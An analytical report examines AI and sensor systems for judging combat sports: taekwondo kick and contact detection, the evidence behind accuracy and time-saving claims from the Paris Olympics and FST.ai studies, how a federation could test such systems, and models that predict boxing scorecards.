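In the example of a turning head kick with 91.7% confidence, the torso rotates at an average of 105 degrees per second for half a second, or about 52 degrees. That is below all three cut-offs, unless much of the turn happened before the clip began. The neural network and the rotation rule could therefore disagree about the same kick, so the developers need to decide which takes priority.

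Rotation is also hard to measure from a flat image. The software has to infer it from how the shoulders and hips move, and an athlete facing the camera can look much like one facing away. If the pose estimator swaps the left and right shoulders, the torso appears to make half a turn in an instant. This error could turn a three-point kick into a six-point one.

These problems are worth solving because recognising the turn may be the best use of cameras in bouts where headgear sensors already measure the impact.

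### Adding sensors to the athlete's gear

Sensors on the body offer another way to recognise a turn, and nothing can block their view. Mistri (2025), in *AI-Driven Real-Time Kick Classification in Olympic Taekwondo Using Sensor Fusion*, proposes adding several to the protector and scoring system (PSS), which already measures force at the trunk and often detects head kicks with magnets in the athlete's socks and magnetic sensors in the opponent's headgear. Mistri would add three things:

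- accelerometers, which measure changes in speed, at the waist or upper back and possibly on each foot
- gyroscopes, which measure rotation, in the same places
- more magnets or radio (RFID) tags on the toes, instep and heel, to show which part of the foot came close to the protector

Combining different kinds of sensor in this way is called sensor fusion. The force sensor measures how hard the hit was, the tags locate the foot, and the motion sensors track how the athlete moved. If a knee strikes the trunk protector in a clinch, for example, the software detects force but no signal from a foot tag, so it can alert the referee instead of awarding points.

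The software first finds the kick in a continuous stream of data by looking for a spike in force, or for a sharp acceleration of the foot together with a rotation of the body. It then reduces the data around that moment to features such as peak acceleration, the duration of the kick and the fastest rotation of the hips.

A support vector machine (SVM) names the technique from these features. With only two kinds of kick, it calculates a score:

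score = w · x + b

Here x is the list of features, w gives each feature a weight, and b is a constant. A positive score means one kind of kick and a negative score means the other. Training chooses the w and b that leave the widest gap between the two groups of examples. To recognise more than two kinds of kick, developers combine several of these machines. The score is related to the distance from the dividing line, so developers need a further step to convert it into a probability such as "95% confident". If confidence is low, Mistri would go back to the ordinary PSS result or ask the referee.

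Mistri has not built this system, but other researchers have tested parts of the idea. In *Development of an Inertial Sensor Module for Categorizing Anomalous Kicks in Taekwondo*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2022) used a small wireless module to separate normal kicks from kicks that shouldn't score, with 97.5% accuracy. *Design and Analysis of Electronic Head Protector for Taekwondo Sports* describes a helmet fitted with an accelerometer and a gyroscope to tell a legal roundhouse kick from an illegal jab. Both tasks are narrower than naming every kick in a match.

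Motion sensors are prone to drift. A gyroscope measures how fast something turns, and the software adds up these readings to get an angle, so small errors add up too. If the sensor is off by half a degree per second, the angle will be wrong by 60 degrees at the end of a two-minute round. Over a half-second kick, the same fault adds only a quarter of a degree, so the software should measure each turn from the start of the kick rather than the start of the round.

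Mistri points out that a high force threshold misses quick, skilful kicks, while a low one gives points for accidental grazes. More sensors can provide evidence about light contact, but the federation still has to choose the threshold. A tag can show that the foot came within a few centimetres of the headgear, and an accelerometer can show that the movement was a kick.

Mistri would also change the points to encourage more spectacular fighting, giving one for a front-leg roundhouse kick and five for a 360-degree "tornado" kick. A federation could adopt the sensors without the new points, or reject both.

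### Where the 96–98% accuracy comes from

Mistri supports the proposal by citing an accuracy of 96–98% from *Recognition of TaeKwonDo kicking techniques based on accelerometer sensors* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2024). Liu, Yang and colleagues tested something much simpler than the system Mistri proposes.

Liu and colleagues recruited 20 people at Beijing Sport University, half of them professional taekwondo athletes and half amateurs who had never taken a belt test. Each person stood in a fighting stance and kicked at the sound of a beep every four seconds. They did six front, six roundhouse, six side and six back kicks with one leg, then repeated the set with the other. The researchers mention no opponent or target in their description of the procedure.

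The participants wore accelerometers on the waist and both ankles, without gyroscopes, magnets or tags. The accelerometers took 30 readings a second, so each four-second kick produced 120 readings per channel. Mistri describes the study as having "120 samples", which seems to confuse readings with kicks. The procedure should have produced 960 kicks.

The researchers trained the SVM on 70% of the kicks and tested it on the rest. It identified 97% correctly with all three sensors, 96% with the waist and right ankle sensors, and 98% with the waist sensor alone. The quoted range therefore compares three sets of sensors and doesn't show how accuracy varied between athletes or conditions. With about 288 test kicks, the difference between 96% and 98% is about six kicks, which is too few to show that one sensor is better than three.

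The ankle sensors' range may also have been too small. Both recorded a maximum of exactly 8 g on one axis, which suggests that they had reached their limit. The contact example in FST.ai has a deceleration of 106 m/s², or almost 11 g. Jang and colleagues included a separate sensor for high accelerations, and a competition system would probably need one too.

A bigger problem is that the researchers seem to have split the data by kick rather than by athlete. The SVM could then have been trained on some of an athlete's kicks and tested on others recorded a few seconds apart. This is much easier than recognising kicks from an athlete who isn't in the training data. A fairer test would exclude several athletes from training.

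The conditions were also very different from a match. The athletes didn't feint, throw combinations or collide with anybody, and the researchers knew when each kick began. Kicks into the air also differ in speed from kicks that land. Vagner and colleagues found that elite athletes' roundhouse kicks were 14% faster into a target than into the air, while less advanced athletes' front kicks were about 31% faster into the air. Both kinds are common in matches, where more kicks miss than land, according to *Lower limb electromyographic characteristics and implications of taekwondo roundhouse kick*.

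Some of the SVM's mistakes would affect scoring more than others. Confusing a front kick with a side kick doesn't change the points under the current rules, but missing a back kick does, because it involves a turn. The SVM did worst on right-leg back kicks. It found 91% of them, and only 88% of the kicks it labelled as right-leg back kicks really were. This may be chance, since the test probably included only about 36 kicks of each kind and the SVM did much better on left-leg back kicks. It would still be the first thing to check in a larger study.

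Despite these limits, I think the study is useful because it shows that four basic kicks produce clearly different signals at the waist. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested few people and few techniques, and that a waist sensor could not show whether a roundhouse kick landed with the instep or the ball of the foot. The problem arises when others repeat the accuracy figure without these conditions. For instance, the review *Limb biomechanics in combat sports* cites an accuracy above 96% from a single waist sensor as a sign of the method's potential.

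Mistri accepts that 98% isn't enough for the Olympics and suggests aiming for almost 99.99%. Even if the software made no mistakes, it would need to classify about 30,000 kicks before an organiser could be 95% confident that it was wrong less than once in 10,000. Mistri's proposed pilot would start with one national-level athlete doing each kick about ten times.

### How an operator can spot a failure

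Someone at the event has to watch the system as well as the match. If the software displays the skeleton, the calculated speeds and the raw sensor readings, a trained operator can spot signs of many failures without understanding the neural network.

| Step | Typical failure | What the operator would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | Blur or lost frames | The foot is a streak in the still image, or the frame numbers have gaps |
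| Finding joints | An arm or body hides the ankle (occlusion) | The ankle's confidence drops, or its dot leaves the leg |
| Following joints | The software swaps two legs or two athletes | The skeletons change colour or side, or a foot exceeds 20 m/s |
| Naming the technique | A slide or feint counts as a kick | The label doesn't match the slow-motion replay |
| Testing contact | The foot passes in front of the head or hits a raised arm | Another camera shows a gap or the arm |
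| Assigning points | The turn is close to the cut-off | The angle is within a few degrees of the cut-off, or differs between cameras |
| Motion sensors | Drift, a loose strap or a reading beyond the sensor's range | The sensor shows rotation while the athlete stands still, or its peaks have flat tops |
| Force sensors and tags | Light contact, or a close pass without contact | The force is just below the threshold, or a tag responds without any force |
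| Combining the data | The clocks of the cameras and sensors disagree | The force peak comes before the foot arrives in the video |

The operator can check for some sensor and timing errors before each match. While an athlete stands still for a few seconds, the sensors should show no rotation, and the accelerometer should read 1 g because of gravity. A light tap on the headgear in front of the cameras shows whether the video and sensor timestamps match.

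The most dangerous failures look normal to the operator. When a foot passes in front of a head without touching it, the system may track the skeleton perfectly, identify the technique correctly and still suggest a score with high confidence. If only one camera has a clear view, nothing on the screen will warn the operator of the mistake.

An organiser can look for these errors before the tournament by staging them. Two athletes could perform a few hundred kicks from different directions, some touching the headgear, some stopping a few centimetres short and some landing on a raised arm. Close-up cameras or pressure-sensitive film on the headgear would record which kicks touched it. If the software keeps reporting contact for near misses from one side of the mat, that side needs another camera, or the software shouldn't suggest rulings on kicks from there.

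## How often the models are wrong on contested taekwondo calls

Staged kicks can show whether a contact test works, but not how often it is wrong on contested calls. Taekwondo has two sets of published results on calls that coaches challenged. *Faster, more accurate?* used ChatGPT-4.5 and the pose estimator OpenPose to re-judge video reviews from the Paris Olympics. The other set comes from the developers of FST.ai.

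In the Paris test, the model disagreed with the review jury on 9 of 177 clips, or 5.1%. In most of the nine, nobody knows whether the model or the jury was right, so the number of model mistakes is hard to establish.

### Re-judging the Paris reviews

In four of the 255 reviews at Paris, both coaches challenged the same action, so there were 251 separate incidents. Ten had unusable footage. The other 241 became clips of 3 to 19 seconds.

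The researchers gave ChatGPT-4.5 the competition rules and 300 still images: 200 of head kicks, 50 of the boundary line and 50 of possible falls, with each group split evenly between yes and no. After each answer they told the model whether it was right, and asked it to explain its reasoning if it was wrong. Feedback in a chat doesn't change a model's weights, so this was closer to a long briefing than to "deep learning", as the researchers call it. Two sample images carry a Paris 2024 credit, so some of the 300 may have come from the same Games that the model later judged.

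The software found possible contacts by locating the kicker's foot and the opponent's helmet and picking out frames in which they were at most ten pixels apart. The actual distance depends on how large the helmet appears on screen. Ten pixels is 2.5 cm if a 25 cm helmet is 100 pixels wide, but more than 6 cm if the helmet is only 40 pixels wide.

In a pilot on the 63 clips from the first day, the model's decision matched the jury's on 59 (93.7%). In the other four, the jury had awarded a head kick and the model hadn't. An expert panel judged that the model was wrong on all four, so the researchers added an instruction that even slight contact between the toes and the headgear counts. The model's answer then changed on all four.

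Of the 178 clips from the remaining three days, one was corrupt. The table shows the results for the other 177. "Yes" means the coach's request should succeed.

| | Model: no | Model: yes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jury: no | 74 | 6 | 80 |
| Jury: yes | 3 | 94 | 97 |
| Total | 77 | 100 | 177 |

The agreement rate is (74 + 94) / 177 = 0.949. Some of this agreement would happen by luck, and Cohen's kappa subtracts it. The jury's answer was yes on 97 of 177 clips and the model's on 100, so if the two had nothing to do with each other, they would still agree this often:

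(97/177 × 100/177) + (80/177 × 77/177) = 0.310 + 0.197 ≈ 0.506

Kappa compares the agreement beyond luck with the most that was possible:

κ = (0.949 − 0.506) / (1 − 0.506) ≈ 0.897

The researchers use a 1977 scale on which agreement above 0.81 counts as "almost perfect". The scale doesn't measure how much each disagreement matters, and here a single one usually means three points. They also report that the agreement is statistically significant (p < 0.001), but this shows only that the model's answers had some connection with the jury's.

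Their comparison of acceptance rates is also weaker than it looks. The jury accepted 55% of the requests and the model 56%, which they describe as "remarkable consistency", but errors in opposite directions cancel out in these totals. A model that wrongly added 40 head kicks and missed 40 others would match the jury's percentage exactly.

### Nine disagreements out of how many?

Across the pilot and the test, there were 13 disagreements in 240 usable clips, or 5.4%. The abstract reports 9 disagreements in 241 cases, which would be 3.7%, but that total includes the pilot clips while the nine disagreements all come from the 177 test clips. The four pilot errors are left out.

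The researchers had predicted an error rate of 2%, or three or four disagreements in the main test. If the true rate were 2%, nine or more disagreements would occur only about 1% of the time. Because the test had so few clips, the true rate of disagreement could be anywhere from roughly 3% to 9%.

The disagreement rate is probably a little higher for head kicks than overall. According to an earlier version of the abstract of *Faster, more accurate?*, all nine disagreements involved head strikes. If head kicks made up the same share of the test as of all the Paris reviews, the test included about 145 of them, and the model disagreed with the jury on about 6%.

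There were no disagreements on the remaining 30 or so clips, which showed other calls. However, a model that was wrong on one call in ten would still have about a 4% chance of making no mistakes on 30 clips. These clips also covered several kinds of call, with only a few clips of each. The study provides almost no evidence about turning kicks, where cameras may be most useful under the current rules.

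### What the experts made of the nine

After the test, a panel of one international referee, one national referee and three coaches reviewed the nine disagreements. They classed two as model errors and seven as "controversial judgments", and all five agreed that still images alone could not settle those seven.

In two of the seven disagreements, the jury awarded a head kick and the model didn't detect one. Some camera angles suggested that the defender's hands had blocked the foot. In the other five, the jury rejected the request for a head kick but the model detected one, and some angles clearly showed the foot touching the helmet.

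The model may have been right in all five of those cases, because a head-kick request in Paris needed only contact between the foot and the headgear. But the jury could also reject a request for reasons unrelated to contact, such as an earlier penalty. A model that only looks for contact would then get the ruling wrong even though it had identified the contact correctly.

The same nine clips therefore allow very different conclusions:

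| If the seven unsettled rulings were... | Model errors | Jury errors |
|---|---|---|
| all correct | 9 (5.1%) | 0 |
| all wrong | 2 (1.1%) | 7 (4.0%) |

The study measures how often the model agreed with the jury, but it can't measure how often either was correct, because there is no reliable set of right answers, known as ground truth, for these seven calls. The jury made more than three times as many mistakes as the model if it was wrong on all seven, but if it was right, the model did much worse than the researchers had predicted.

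Even the range from 1.1% to 5.1% assumes that the other 168 rulings were right. The panel reviewed only disagreements, so it couldn't find mistakes that the model and the jury shared. Such mistakes are quite likely, since a foot that passes in front of a head can fool both a person and a program. Medical statisticians call reviewing only the disagreements discrepant analysis, and it tends to make a new test look better than it is. Checking a random sample of the agreements would have helped.

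It is also too early to call all seven ambiguous from still images alone, since slow-motion video from every camera might have settled some of them.

### What the jury's screens gave away

The clips came from the jury's replay screens, which the organisers had broadcast for transparency. The researchers wanted to give the model the same angles as the officials had, and they cut out the moment when the jury signalled its decision.

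However, the clips still reflected much of the jury's work. Officials had already found the kick and chosen the cameras, and they may have slowed or paused the video at the critical moment. Juries probably linger on a shot that shows a toe on the headgear, and may keep switching angles if they haven't found one. The model's answers could reflect how the jury handled the video even if the model was bad at recognising contact.

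A screenshot of the experiment in *Faster, more accurate?* shows the model splitting a video into frames by the second and finding successful kicks in frames four and five. If the model really worked with about one frame per second, it would almost never have caught the moment of contact in footage at normal speed. Catching it would have been much easier if the jury had already frozen the picture there, so this help may have mattered.

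Giving the model only the views on the jury's screens could also make it less accurate. In both cases that the panel classed as model errors, the officials had looked at fewer angles because the kick seemed clear to them, so the model had fewer too. In a real review, a person or a system would have to choose the angles first, and the test leaves out that step.

Changing the instructions after the pilot was reasonable, since the main test used clips from other days. But the four corrected answers don't count as evidence, because the researchers wrote the new instruction to fix those clips. The change may also have made the model more likely to award kicks. Before it, all four disagreements were over kicks that the jury had awarded and the model had not. Afterwards, six of the nine were over kicks that the model had awarded and the jury had not. The numbers are small, but they suggest that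 one sentence in the instructions can affect who gets three points.

A chatbot can also answer the same question differently on another day. The researchers recorded each judgement as soon as the model gave it, so the results don't show how many would have changed in a second run. ChatGPT-4.5 is now an old model. A newer one may do better or fail on different clips, so a federation can't assume the 5.1% still applies.

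The researchers expect AI to be especially valuable at regional competitions, which often lack top referees. According to the study, however, international competitions use four 4K cameras, while most other events have only two, with inconsistent resolution. A model that did well on Olympic footage could therefore do much worse at regional competitions.

### The 81% time saving

According to the abstract, the model also cut the average review time by about 81%. The calculation is (47 − 9) / 47 = 0.81, where 47 seconds was the shortest human review at Paris and 9 seconds was the longest the model took on a clip. Neither number is an average. This comparison is unfavourable to the model, and comparing true averages might give a larger saving.

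The bigger problem is that the two times cover different work. A human review includes searching several seconds of footage for the kick, whereas the model received a short clip of it. The model's time also leaves out the referee's confirmation of each answer, which the researchers recommend.

If AI cut review times by more than half, as predicted, a review that now takes 47 seconds would leave the jury about 14 seconds to watch the evidence and decide after the model had taken nine. That may be enough to judge whether a foot crossed the boundary line, but it is tight for judging whether a toe touched a chin strap. A jury in a hurry is also more likely to accept the software's suggestion.

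### FST.ai's results from Fujairah

Shariatmadar and colleagues report that FST.ai classified head kicks with 92.8% accuracy at the cadet world championships in Fujairah, compared with 79.2% for human review alone. They also report that the average review time fell from 89.3 to 4.6 seconds.

The paper describes the Fujairah work both as a simulation run in parallel with the official replay system and as a deployment in which referees could see overlays and override the software.

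The 4.6 seconds could be the time until the jury ruled if the system was deployed, though that would be remarkably quick. In a simulation, they are more likely to be the time until the software produced a suggestion. In the first paper, Shariatmadar and Osman promised a suggestion within 3 to 5 seconds, and in one of their examples the jury then takes up to 3 more seconds to confirm it.

The figures for time saved are also inconsistent. The text gives 94.8%, which is close to the reduction from 89.3 seconds (89.7 in another passage) to 4.6. The abstract gives 85%, which would leave a review of about 13 seconds.

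The first paper gives 30 to 90 seconds as the typical length of a replay review. The 85% reduction may have been calculated from the low end of that range, since 4.6 seconds is 85% shorter than 30, but this is only a guess. The choice of baseline matters a lot, because an average of 89 seconds would be at the very top of the developers' own range.

The accuracy figures vary too:

| What Shariatmadar and colleagues measured | Accuracy |
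|---|---|
| Head kicks at the championships | 92.8% |
| Model against the jury's consensus | 92.7% |
| 326 decisions logged at the championships | 91.3% |
| Valid head kicks, in an example with a three-second clip | 94.2% |
| Spinning kicks, in the same example | 89.6% |
| Spin kicks and side kicks, early prototype | 84.1% |

These could be separate tests, and the first four results don't differ by much. But it is hard to tell how many kicks each percentage is based on. Coaches at the championships made 156 replay requests, and neither 92.8% nor 79.2% can be a share of 156. For example, 145 correct answers would give 92.9%, and 144 would give 92.3%. So the results for head kicks must come from some other set of cases.

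The models' lower accuracy on spinning kicks deserves more attention, because a mistake about whether a kick included a turn changes the score by two or three points, and sensor headgear can't correct it.

The 79.2% accuracy figure for human review is hard to explain. Shariatmadar and colleagues measure accuracy, at least for the 92.7% result, as agreement with the jury's consensus. If the jury's ruling is correct by definition, the jury can't be wrong a fifth of the time. Perhaps the 79.2% compares individual officials with the group, or perhaps experts judged the kicks again later with more time. Either comparison would be sensible, but they measure different things.

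The 79.2% figure for human accuracy in Fujairah also fits badly with the Paris study. If the Paris jury had been right only that often, a model that agreed with it on 94.9% of clips could have been right on at most 84.3%. Fujairah was a different event with younger athletes, so both results could be true. Still, it is misleading to cite the high agreement in Paris alongside the low human accuracy in Fujairah as if both favoured AI.

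Developers labelled more than 1,200 hours of competition video as training data, and the labels include the referee's verdict. A model trained on verdicts can learn the referees' mistakes, and if it is tested against the same kind of label, those mistakes will count as correct answers.

The people who reported these results also have a stake in them. Shariatmadar chairs Luxembourg's referees, and a co-author directs World Taekwondo's sport department. Their knowledge of the sport is useful for building the system, but a federation should want someone else to test it.

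### Newer tests in other sports

More recent work doesn't settle the question for taekwondo. Barratt (2026), a PhD thesis at Sheffield Hallam University, is about measuring the positions of elite taekwondo athletes and the distances between them. This could help analyse tactics, but the thesis doesn't test rulings.

The closest newer test, *RefereeBench* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), doesn't include combat sports. It tested general-purpose AI models on 925 videos from 11 sports, including football, handball and water polo. For each video, the models answered seven multiple-choice questions, such as whether there was a foul, which foul it was, when it happened and what the penalty should be. The best models, Doubao-Seed-1.8 and Gemini-3-Pro, got only about 60% right.

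This result can't be compared directly with the 95% agreement in Paris. The questions in *RefereeBench* usually had four options and tested knowledge of penalties as well as recognition of fouls. In Paris, the model mostly answered yes-or-no questions about contact, using clips that officials had already narrowed down. Newer models would probably also score higher.

The kinds of mistake the models made are more useful to a taekwondo federation than their overall score. The models could often recognise that something had happened and who was involved, but they had trouble applying the rules and finding the decisive moment. They also frequently reported fouls in clips of normal play. The Paris study couldn't have revealed this, because all its clips came from incidents that coaches had challenged.

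### A test that a federation could run

A federation first has to write down the question the software must answer. "Was this a valid head kick?" is too vague because the answer depends on the equipment. With conventional headgear, the question can still be whether the foot touched the head, but with sensor headgear it would be better to test whether the athlete turned, fell or crossed the line.

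The developers should finalize the model, its instructions and its thresholds before the test. If they change even a sentence of the instructions after seeing the results, they need to repeat the test with new clips.

At least three experienced referees who didn't work at the event should judge each clip separately, without seeing the original ruling, the model's answer or each other's answers. Xu and colleagues used a similar method, in which a second expert labelled each clip independently and a senior referee settled any disagreement.

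A taekwondo test should also record the disagreements that a senior referee settles, since otherwise ambiguous calls look like clear ones. Referees should be able to answer "can't tell" as well as yes or no. Taekwondo officials already accept that a replay may not be enough. Under Taekwondo Canada's guidance (2026), for example, the referee calls in senior officials if a replay of a possibly faked injury isn't "clear and obvious".

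The federation can calculate accuracy for the clips on which the referees agree. For the rest, it should report only how often the referees disagreed and what the model's decisions were. It could also include staged kicks with pressure-sensitive film on the headgear, for which the right answer doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

The referees and the model should get the original footage from every camera, starting several seconds before the action and without the jury's pauses or zooms, so that the model has to find the kick by itself. *Towards AI-Powered Video Assistant Referee System (VARS) for Association Football* (Held, Cioppa and colleagues, 2024) describes a football system built around several views of the same incident. A second run with only two cameras, as at a smaller event, would show how much worse the model does with fewer views.

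Challenged clips are a poor guide to how a system behaves during the rest of a match. In Paris, the model's answer differed from the jury's for 3.1% of accepted requests and 7.5% of rejected ones. Suppose athletes throw 1,000 kicks at the head and 50 of them make contact. At the Paris rates, the model would find 48 of the 50 but also report 71 contacts that never happened, so about 60% of its reports would be false. Kappa would fall from 0.90 to 0.54, even though the model's error rates were the same.

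Most kicks that miss are easier to judge than the ones coaches challenge, so the real number of false reports would probably be much lower. Measuring the difference requires unchallenged footage. The federation could choose some matches at random and have the referees judge every head kick, turn and possible boundary foul in them. It should report these results separately from those for challenged calls, because a combined average would depend on the mix of clips.

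**Errors by type and direction.** A single accuracy figure hides who gains from the mistakes. Under the current rules, they have these effects:

| Call | If the model misses it | If the model reports it wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Foot touches conventional headgear | The kicker loses 3 points, or 6 with a turn | The kicker gains 3 or 6 points |
| Turn before a scoring kick | The kicker loses 2 points for the trunk or 3 for the head | The kicker gains 2 or 3 points |
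| Fall, or foot over the line | The opponent loses 1 point, or 2 in the last ten seconds | The opponent gains 1 or 2 points, and the athlete is closer to losing the round on penalties |

To show with 95% confidence that the model misses fewer than 2% of turns, the federation would need to test it on about 150 real turns if it misses none, or about 315 if it misses two. Testing for false reports of turns would require a similar number of kicks without a turn. The footage would probably have to come from several events, which is useful anyway because a model can do well in one arena and badly under different lighting.

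The federation should run the model on every clip several times and count how often its answer changes. It should also store the confidence score for each answer, since the Paris researchers suggest letting the model decide alone when its confidence is above 90%.

The independent referees should test the jury's original rulings in the same way as the model's answers. Comparing the two error rates, say 4% of clear calls for the jury and 3% for the model, is much fairer than treating the jury as perfect. The federation should also check whether the jury and the model make the same mistakes. A model that is slightly worse than the jury could still help it if the model errs on different kicks. If it errs on the same kicks, it would mostly make the jury more confident in wrong rulings.

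To measure the time saved, juries could review a set of recorded incidents, a randomly chosen half with the software and the rest without it. The clock should start when the coach raises the card and stop when the jury signals its ruling, so that the measured time includes checking the software's answer.

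## Calls that depend on judgement: boxing rounds and fencing priority

Footage can confirm a touch on the headgear but not the winner of a close boxing round, so developers have no set of correct scores for software that judges such rounds. The software has to detect the punches and then weigh each one against everything else in the round. Software for foil fencing has to recognise what both fencers did and then work out which of them was attacking. In either sport, it can detect the actions accurately and still produce a poor ruling.

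Dunn (2017) notes in *Human behaviours associated with dominance* that amateur boxing counted clean blows until 2013 and then moved to subjective scoring of rounds. Software that only counted punches, even with perfect accuracy, would bring back a system that the sport has dropped.

### Turning punches into a scorecard

Jabbr, the company behind the DeepStrike punch statistics, has tried to learn how judges weigh what happens in a round. In *Interpretable Prediction and Large-Scale Analysis of Judging in Professional Boxing*, duBoef, Romeas and colleagues (2026) used DeepStrike to extract statistics from 7,323 professional rounds, matched them to the judges' scores and built a points-based scoring system. They presented the system at the MIT Sloan Sports Analytics Conference in March.

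Systems like this usually give each statistic a weight. In a simple version, the software takes the difference between the two boxers on each statistic, multiplies it by the weight and adds up the results:

d = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + ...

It then converts d into the probability that a judge gives the round to boxer A:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ)

Training finds the weights that best reproduce the judges' scores. Suppose A landed four more punches than B, but B landed three more hard ones. If every landed punch is worth 0.1 and a hard one adds 0.3, then d = 0.4 − 0.9 = −0.5, and A has a 38% chance of getting the round. If a hard punch adds only 0.1, the same punches give d = 0.1, and A's chance rises to 52%.

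*FightTracker* (2023) applied a related formula to the Ultimate Fighting Championship (UFC), the main mixed martial arts promotion. It used nine statistics from each round to predict the score that at least two of the three judges gave. In 875 rounds that the judges scored 10–9 for the fighter in the blue corner, the prediction matched the judges' score 693 times (79%).

The abstract by duBoef and colleagues gives no comparable percentage. It describes the system's accuracy as "within the range of professional judges", which could mean that the model only matches the least consistent judge. One-sided rounds also inflate any such figure. If the model and all the judges agree on seven clear rounds in ten, and the model guesses at random in the other three, it will still match the judges 85% of the time. A federation would need separate results for close rounds, along with how often the judges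 agree with each other in those rounds.

Somebody other than Jabbr would also need to produce them. Allan Svejstrup, one of the four authors, is Jabbr's chief executive, and duBoef is a long-time research intern there. When Jabbr announced the paper, it called it "a milestone for the history books" and said that scorecard predictions would become a feature of its camera system. The conference chose the paper as one of seven finalists from nearly 200 submissions, but that does not replace an independent test on new fights.

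### What the statistics leave out

The weights apply only to what the software measures. According to TNW, Jabbr measures two of boxing's vaguest criteria by timing how long a boxer meets them. A boxer counts as "aggressive" while throwing punches with full commitment, starting or finishing exchanges, or throwing a lot of punches. Ring generalship is measured as "pressure", the time a boxer spends moving forward as the opponent retreats, keeping the opponent on the ropes or in a corner, or staying close without clinching.

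These definitions are sensible, but they favour boxers who come forward. A boxer who controls a fight by stepping back and countering would get little credit for pressure, although a judge might well consider this good ring generalship. A boxer can also rate as aggressive while missing with most punches. Training on scorecards may reduce the weight given to a poor statistic, but it can't add a quality that nobody measured.

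Punch statistics don't include the referee's penalties. At the Commonwealth Games in Glasgow in August 2026, Dimeji Shittu won the first round of a final unanimously, lost two points for ducking too low, and lost the bout to Ankush Panghal. Commentators thought Shittu had been by far the better boxer, according to sports engineer Haake (2026) in *Is AI ready to judge a boxing match?* A scorecard model would need the deductions as a separate input, or it could name the wrong winner even if it scored every round correctly.

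### Hidden body shots and the force of a punch

The body shots that cameras miss at close range can change who wins a round. Suppose boxer A lands 20 punches to the body and five to the head, while boxer B lands five to the body and 18 to the head. A leads 25 to 23. If the software misses one body shot in five but sees every head shot, it will put B ahead 22 to 21. A bigger training set wouldn't fix this, because the error always hurts the boxer who lands more body shots.

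Much of the public research does not address this problem. In *BoxingVI*, Kumar, Baghel and colleagues (2025) labelled 6,915 punches from 20 YouTube videos, mostly of people shadow boxing, hitting a bag or doing sparring drills, and left scenes with two interacting boxers to future work. Results can be modest even with one camera and a short list of techniques. In *Development of an Automated Method for Performance Analysis in Boxing*, Seminaro reached an average accuracy of 77% at telling guards and punches apart.

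*BoxMind* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) did use real matches. Annotators labelled 10,900 events in 80 rounds, and for each punch the software records the hand, range, type, target and whether the knuckles landed cleanly. The Chinese national team used the system to prepare for the Paris Olympics. It predicted the winners of Olympic bouts from earlier fights with 87.5% accuracy, but this does not measure how accurately it can judge a bout. Elo, a rating system that uses only past wins and losses, was 75% accurate on the same bouts.

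Even when the camera sees a punch land, it can't easily show how hard it was. The average force is

F = m × Δv / Δt

where m is the mass effectively behind the punch, Δv is the change in the glove's speed and Δt is the time it takes to stop. If a glove stops from 8 m/s in a hundredth of a second with 3 kg behind it, the average force is 2,400 newtons. With 2 kg behind it, the force is 1,600. Video can show the speed of the glove, but the mass depends on how firmly the boxer's arm and body are connected at that moment. The contact would also be over in less than the gap between two frames at 60 frames per second.

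Haake thinks it would be much harder to calculate the forces between two boxers than the path of a tennis ball. A good punch is also hard to define. A boxing coach once answered "Ooomph" when Haake asked for a definition.

Jabbr bases its impact score on how clean the contact was and how the opponent visibly reacted, rather than estimating force directly. A boxer who hides pain well will therefore make the other boxer's punches look weaker, a difficulty human judges also face. DAZN was less cautious, promising viewers real-time power and speed figures for Harlem Eubank's fight with David Papot, as Pick (2026) reports in *Harlem Eubank's next fight will launch innovative tech*. A judge shouldn't rely on such figures without knowing their margin of error.

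### Learning from judges who disagree

Haake's main objection to training AI on scorecards is that judges are inconsistent, and the AI would learn their inconsistencies. This is a bigger problem for some errors than for others.

Judges' random mistakes partly cancel out when their scores are combined. If each of three judges picks the wrong boxer in 20% of rounds, and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is wrong in only about 10%. Training a model on thousands of scored rounds averages out more of these mistakes. The model will also give the same answer every time it scores the same round, which a judge can't guarantee.

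Habits that judges share don't cancel out when a model is trained on many judges' scores. Balmer, Nevill and Lane (2005), in *Do judges enhance home advantage in European championship boxing?*, found that home boxers won a larger share of points decisions than of knockouts. A model trained without data on who is at home can't copy this bias directly, but it may still reproduce some of it. For instance, if home boxers tend to come forward more, training could give too much weight to coming forward. The description of Jabbr's scoring system as "bias-free" therefore goes too far. The system should treat two boxers with identical statistics identically, but its weights can still reflect what judges wrongly reward.

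A single formula also describes an average judge, who may not match any real one. O'Connell, in *Analysis of UFC Judging Criteria*, fitted separate models to individual UFC judges and found that the judges scored fights differently. The ranking of what judges value also depended on the type of model. In a regression, strikes to the head mattered most, while a decision tree and a random forest (many decision trees that vote) gave more importance to strikes on the ground and control time. A federation that wants to rewrite its criteria around the factors in Jabbr's study should first check that those factors don't change with the type of model.

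Another option is to ignore the scorecards and score by the rulebook. Fighters Only describes a 2025 study in which six models scored 52 UFC rounds strictly by mixed martial arts' Unified Rules. The study flagged seven of the rounds (13.5%) as inconsistent with the rules. This approach avoids copying the judges, but it would be harder in boxing, where the written criteria have no fixed order or weights. Someone would have to choose the order and weights, and that choice would decide close rounds.

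A model trained on judges' scores can still help identify judges who score unusually. Suppose a judge has scored 200 rounds in which the model gave one boxer a 95% chance of winning, and that these probabilities are accurate. The judge should have scored about ten of those rounds for the other boxer. If the judge did so 25 times, chance would be a poor explanation, and somebody should review those rounds. The judge may have been right, perhaps because they could see body shots that were hidden from the cameras.

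Jabbr's own example is weaker. In *Canelo vs Crawford*, Jabbr used DeepStrike to question two 115–113 scorecards from Terence Crawford's win over Canelo Álvarez in September 2025. The third judge scored it 116–112, so the cards differed by one round and all three judges had Crawford winning. Jabbr also chose the fight because fans were complaining about it. An audit limited to unpopular decisions will miss bad scoring in fights that few people watched.

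Two AI scorecards can also disagree. *The Ring*'s AI judge scored the second Usyk–Fury fight 118–112, while Jabbr scored it 117.6–110.4, according to Boxing News' *How AI powered judges could change the sport of boxing*. The decimals suggest that Jabbr weights the points in each round by each boxer's chance of winning it. A boxer with an 80% chance in each of 12 rounds would win by exactly 117.6–110.4 under this method. If the software gave each round to the likelier winner, the same boxer would win 120–108. Anyone comparing an AI card with a judge's card therefore needs to know how the system adds up the rounds.

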